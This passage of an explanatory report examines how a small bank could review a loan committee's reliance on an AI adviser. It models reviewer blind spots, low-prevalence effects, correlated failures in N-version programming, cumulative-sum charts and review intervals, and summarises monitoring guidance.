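This is rare direct evidence from mixed teams over several months, but it is small and qualitative. It relies largely on what people said about their work, and people can describe only the misunderstandings they eventually noticed. Lindley and colleagues used AI to help analyse the interviews. They did not measure how often misunderstandings occurred or whether these led to wrong decisions, and they present the three cases as illustrations of their ideas rather than tests.

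One of those ideas is to review at "consequential moments" as well as on fixed dates. These are moments when people are about to act on a record that may be out of date, and when a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. The café's application for a second loan is one, because the bank is about to lend more money based on a rent figure that three documents repeat and nobody has checked. Looking for the lease then would be more useful than waiting for the next quarterly meeting.

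### When an AI system does the reviewing

An AI system could read all 600 files the committee produces in a year, which few banks would pay a person to do. Research on debriefs offers little guidance on how well this would work. Keiser examined 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology mostly had a limited role. In 92% of the debriefs, it helped with the task that people later discussed.

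Whether an AI reviewer could find a mistake depends on what kind it is. Lindley and colleagues cite Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), who distinguish beliefs that lack support, beliefs that are false, beliefs that contradict each other, and omissions. The belief about the café's rent lacks support, and an AI system with access to all the documents could report that none of them is a lease. The belief about the bakery's sales growth is false, and the system could discover this if it read the accounts correctly. The haulage firm's rent is an omission, and the system couldn't find it by reading the documents because nobody ever wrote it down.

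The AI system would have to ask questions to find an omission. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to check that they and the other speaker understood each other. Those models are now old, and the scientists' experience shows that an agent can bring out hidden differences when people set it up to ask questions. An AI reviewer that questioned each committee member separately might therefore find more than a reviewer that only read the files, but nobody appears to have tested whether this works for shared errors.

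It is also a problem if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the adviser. Kim and colleagues saw this when one model marked another's answers, and Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI judges favour the answers of models similar to themselves. Both results concern AI systems working without people.

A calculation shows how such a reviewer could mislead the bank. Suppose the committee followed its adviser on 50 files and was wrong on ten. An AI reviewer, also wrong on ten of the 50, judges every file again and flags each one on which it disagrees with the committee:

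| Reviewer's errors | Wrong decisions flagged | Wrong decisions missed | Right decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the adviser's | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Correlation of 0.5 with the adviser's | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Identical to the adviser's | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In each of the first two rows, half of the flagged decisions are wrong. If the bank investigated only the flagged files, both reviewers would seem equally good at picking out mistakes, although one misses three times as many as the other. The worse reviewer might even make a better impression, because it agrees with the committee on 84% of files, compared with 68% for the independent reviewer, and gives the staff half as many flags to investigate.

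Choosing a reviewer from a different company would help only a little. The bank could learn more by adding files with known mistakes, including the kinds its adviser tends to make, and counting how many the AI reviewer flags. The reviewer also needs the original accounts because, however different the two models are, it cannot find the grant from the adviser's summary of the bakery alone.

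## How often to review, how many cases, and by whom

The bank can have more files reviewed, hold reviews more often or choose a different reviewer. A simple model helps to compare these options. Let

- e be the share of the committee's decisions that are wrong
- β be the share of those errors that the reviewer would also make
- d be the chance that the reviewer catches any of the other errors
- n be the number of files in the review, chosen at random

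Each file then has a chance of e × d × (1 − β) of giving the reviewer an error to report. The chance that the review finds at least one is

1 − (1 − e × d × (1 − β))ⁿ

Suppose that 10% of decisions are wrong and that the reviewer catches 80% of the errors they would not make themselves:

| β | Finds at least one error in 20 files | Finds at least three in 20 files | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
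|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 21% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 4% | 74 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.05% | 373 |

Reducing β from 0.9 to 0.5 improves the review about as much as reading five times as many files, and if β is 1, no number of files is enough.

A reviewer who reads only the AI adviser's summaries instead of the accounts will have a higher β, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer misses. β differs from the correlation between errors. A reviewer who is wrong on a random 10% of files makes errors independently of the committee but still has a β of 0.1. The AI reviewer whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the adviser's missed six of the ten wrong decisions, so its β was 0.6.

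This crude model omits false alarms and treats all errors as equally easy to find, but it is good enough to show which choices matter most.

### One error is not a pattern

A reviewer who finds one wrong decision in 20 files has learned little about the committee, because the result is compatible with a rate of detectable errors anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

The reviewer probably needs several examples to discover that the adviser counts grants as sales. The chance of finding three is 21% only if every error has this cause. If only half of the errors involve grants, a reviewer with a β of 0 has a 4% chance of finding three that do. After finding the first grant error, the reviewer would do better to stop sampling at random and pull out every recent file in which the applicant received a grant.

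A review that finds nothing can also be weak evidence. With a β of 0, a clean review of 20 files is nearly four times as likely if the committee's error rate is 2% as if it is 10%. With a β of 0.9, it is only 1.1 times as likely, so the bank should hardly change its opinion of the committee.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of visible errors may be generous. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That figure already includes errors the physicians would have made themselves, so it corresponds to the whole product d × (1 − β). At a 30% catch rate, a review of 20 files would find at least one error 46% of the time.

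The catch rate also depends on how many lines the reviewer looks up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against company accounts, one line at a time. It caught none of the defective drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. One look-up on each of nine files would therefore find more errors than nine look-ups on one file. But quick checks are probably better at catching mistakes that look suspicious, and the grant in the bakery's summary didn't look suspicious.

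In the experiment's instructions, a look-up counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. A full check of nine lines was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective (27 minutes of checking divided by 600 minutes for a missed error). The bank could do a similar calculation. If a review takes half an hour per file and the other figures are as before, finding each error takes about six hours of work when β is 0 and about 63 hours when β is 0.9.

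Greater accuracy on the types of error an AI system can detect can't make up for the types it can't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in the American food-assistance programme. When people reviewed just the cases that the AI flagged, only 21 jurisdictions met their target for reducing errors, even with a system that caught every error of the types it could detect. When people also did ordinary reviews, 25 met the target with a less accurate system, because those reviews could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged.

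AI reviewers seem to share a weakness in catching omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers, and seven escaped every system tested. All the systems struggled with omissions. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, and the benchmark didn't measure false alarms, but the results suggest that adding more AI reviewers may not reveal what a file leaves out. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, however, caught omissions about as often as other errors.

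### Errors are harder to catch when they are rare

The model treats e and d as separate, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This may be why the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in their normal work, where cancers are rarer, than in the study session. They also raised false alarms on fewer of the healthy cases in normal work (20%, compared with 27% in the study session), although that difference could be due to chance.

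*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

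A successful committee could therefore become harder to review. Suppose its error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer now catches 70% of errors. Even with a β of 0, the reviewer would need to check 427 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments where people learned after every case whether they were right. When most cases are clean, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving reviewers their results in batches may be better, but the evidence on batches comes from a single publication.

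Adding reviewers and taking a vote may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes missed slightly more, as expected when individuals miss more than half. If the bank uses several reviewers, it should investigate every objection rather than take a vote, though this will produce more false alarms.

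Cases with known answers can make reviewers more alert as well as test them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained it, but the improvement was mostly limited to targets like those in the extra displays. Planting grant errors in the bank's review files would probably help reviewers find grant errors, but not a missing rent increase.

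All these experiments tested individuals, mostly on images. Whether reviewers of loan files would respond to rarity in the same way is uncertain.

### Why separate people make the same mistake

An outside reviewer may seem certain to have a low β. Software engineers made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the computer uses the majority result. This greatly improves reliability if the versions fail independently.

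Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran every program on the same million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of them.

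Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot the case in which the angle is 180 degrees when testing whether three points lay on a straight line.

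The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later work has produced similar results.

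In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Their 48 working programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using a different agent or programming language did not remove the overlap. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing the wrong circle around three points.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the failures that occurred in only one program but left many that several programs shared. A second opinion on a loan should likewise be better at catching one member's slip than a mistake that anyone reading the file is likely to make.

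The improvement from voting depends on how different the programs are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

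### Counting failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers plan for shared failures explicitly. A power plant may have several backup pumps, but they are of little use if one flood disables them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe a standard way to measure the risk. If nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause, then

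αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where m is the number of components. Each αₖ is the share of failure events that disabled exactly k of them.

The earlier record of ten loan files shows how this would work for a committee. Seven files had at least one wrong initial answer, but the four members were never all wrong on the same file, so α₄ was 0. After the discussion, only four files had any wrong answers, but all four members were wrong on two of them, so α₄ rose to 0.5. An engineer would also want to know whether the errors on each file had the same cause, which the votes alone can't show.

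A team may struggle to collect enough shared errors to estimate these shares. Even the American nuclear industry has this problem. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, which makes the estimates harder to update. The regulator's researchers update them every five years from 15 years of data. A small bank could not wait that long, so it would have to rely more on planted cases.

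### Moving and fixed baselines

Comparing each review only with the previous one can hide a gradual rise in errors, just as it could hide the slide in the required income ratio. Suppose the committee's error rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month, and the bank investigates only if the rate has risen by at least three points since the last monthly review. The rise is only one point at each review, so the bank never investigates, even though the rate reaches 22% after a year. If the bank compared each month with the original 10%, it would investigate in the third month.

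Real counts vary by chance. With 50 files a month and a constant error rate of 10%, the measured rate would still rise by three points or more in about three months out of ten. The bank would investigate often but learn little, and it might start to ignore the alarms. It needs a fixed baseline and a way to combine evidence from several months.

A fixed baseline has weaknesses too. If the committee was already copying its adviser during the baseline period, the bank will treat copying as normal. The applications may also become harder for reasons unrelated to the committee. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of medical AI, handled such changes by calculating the expected result for each scan from details such as the patient's age and sex. It fitted the calculation only to cases from the baseline period, so later drift could not alter what counted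 as normal.

### Cumulative-sum charts

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954. Bourazas, in lecture slides on the method, explains that simpler charts judge each new observation alone and so discard the recent past. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of how far the results exceed a target:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k)

Here xₜ is the number of wrong decisions in month t, b is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero and never goes below it, so good months can't offset later bad ones. The bank investigates when the total reaches a chosen level, h.

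Suppose the baseline is five wrong decisions a month, the allowance is one and the alarm level is six. Each month the bank adds the number of wrong decisions and subtracts six:

| Month | Wrong decisions out of 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 (alarm) |

The count never rises by more than one file, or two percentage points, from one month to the next. A rule triggered by a three-point rise since the last review would not have detected the change.

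A lower alarm level detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table assumes that errors vary at random around an average, which is either five a month throughout or jumps to eight:

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at five a month | Average time to an alarm after a jump to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 3 | 13 months | 2.1 months |
| Running total reaches 6 | 56 months | 3.6 months |
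| Ten or more wrong decisions in one month | 41 months | 3.7 months |

For a jump this large, the chart with an alarm level of six is only slightly better than watching for a bad month. Cumulative sums are most useful for smaller changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* also describes them as well suited to small, gradual shifts, which methods that use a moving window of recent data tend to miss.

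The chart includes only the errors that somebody finds. If errors rise from five to eight a month, a reviewer with a β of 0.9 who reads every file will still find only about one of the extra errors every four months, so the chart will hardly change.

### How long a problem lasts before anyone finds it

Periodic sampling can find a new kind of mistake even if the total number of errors has barely changed. How long this takes depends on the interval between reviews, T, and the chance that each review finds an example, P. On average, a problem starts halfway between two reviews, and it takes 1/P reviews to find an example. The average wait is therefore

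T × (1/P − 1/2)

Suppose a new fault in the adviser makes 10% of the committee's decisions wrong, and each review covers 20 recent files:

| Reviews | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.7 months | 1.3 months | 6.2 months |
| Quarterly | 2.2 months | 3.9 months | 18.7 months |
| Yearly | 8.8 months | 15.5 months | 75 months |

A quarterly review with a β of 0.5 finds the fault sooner than a monthly review with a β of 0.9, even though it covers a third as many files. The bank would do better to spend its money on giving reviewers the original accounts than on having them read the same summaries every month.

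Repayment records don't share a reviewer's blind spots, but they arrive about a year late and omit rejected applicants. If errors jumped from five to eight a month, a cumulative-sum chart based on perfect outcome data would take almost 16 months to raise an alarm. By then, the committee would have made about 47 extra wrong decisions.

Even with immediate results, the same chart would allow about 11. Sampling and charts both detect problems only after the committee has decided, by which time the bank may have paid out the loans and the rejected businesses may have closed. Late detection is acceptable when each mistake is small and the bank can correct it. If a single bad loan could threaten the bank, someone independent has to check the file before the bank pays out the loan.

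### What official guidance recommends

Current guidance mostly ties the frequency of monitoring to risk instead of setting a fixed interval. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) jointly recommend continuous monitoring after deployment, with its frequency scaled to how close the risk is to patient care. The guidance is voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It supports checking a diagnostic tool more often than a scheduling tool, but it doesn't specify whether monthly checks would be enough.

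Staff in a radiology programme described in *State of the AI* monitor daily to catch technical failures. They also review usage, failures and changes in the data every week, because some trends are hard to see from day to day and a weekly review still leaves time to act before patient care suffers further.

A fixed review schedule may be too slow when circumstances change suddenly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes a widely used sepsis alarm that produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The loan committee could hold an extra review whenever the bank changes its AI adviser or a recession begins.

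American banking guidance is of little help to the committee. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, meaning quantitative methods such as credit scores. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three, describes the new guidance as risk-based, with no enforceable standards. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The bulletin also cites an earlier clarification that the regulator's guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

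A small bank that uses a language model as an adviser must therefore choose its own interval. It could start with how much harm it will accept. If it could tolerate ten wrong decisions from a new fault that causes five a month, it would need to find the fault within two months on average. Monthly reviews of 20 files would achieve that with a β of 0.5. Quarterly reviews would narrowly fail even with a β of 0. With a β of 0.9, the bank would have to review far more than 20 files a month.
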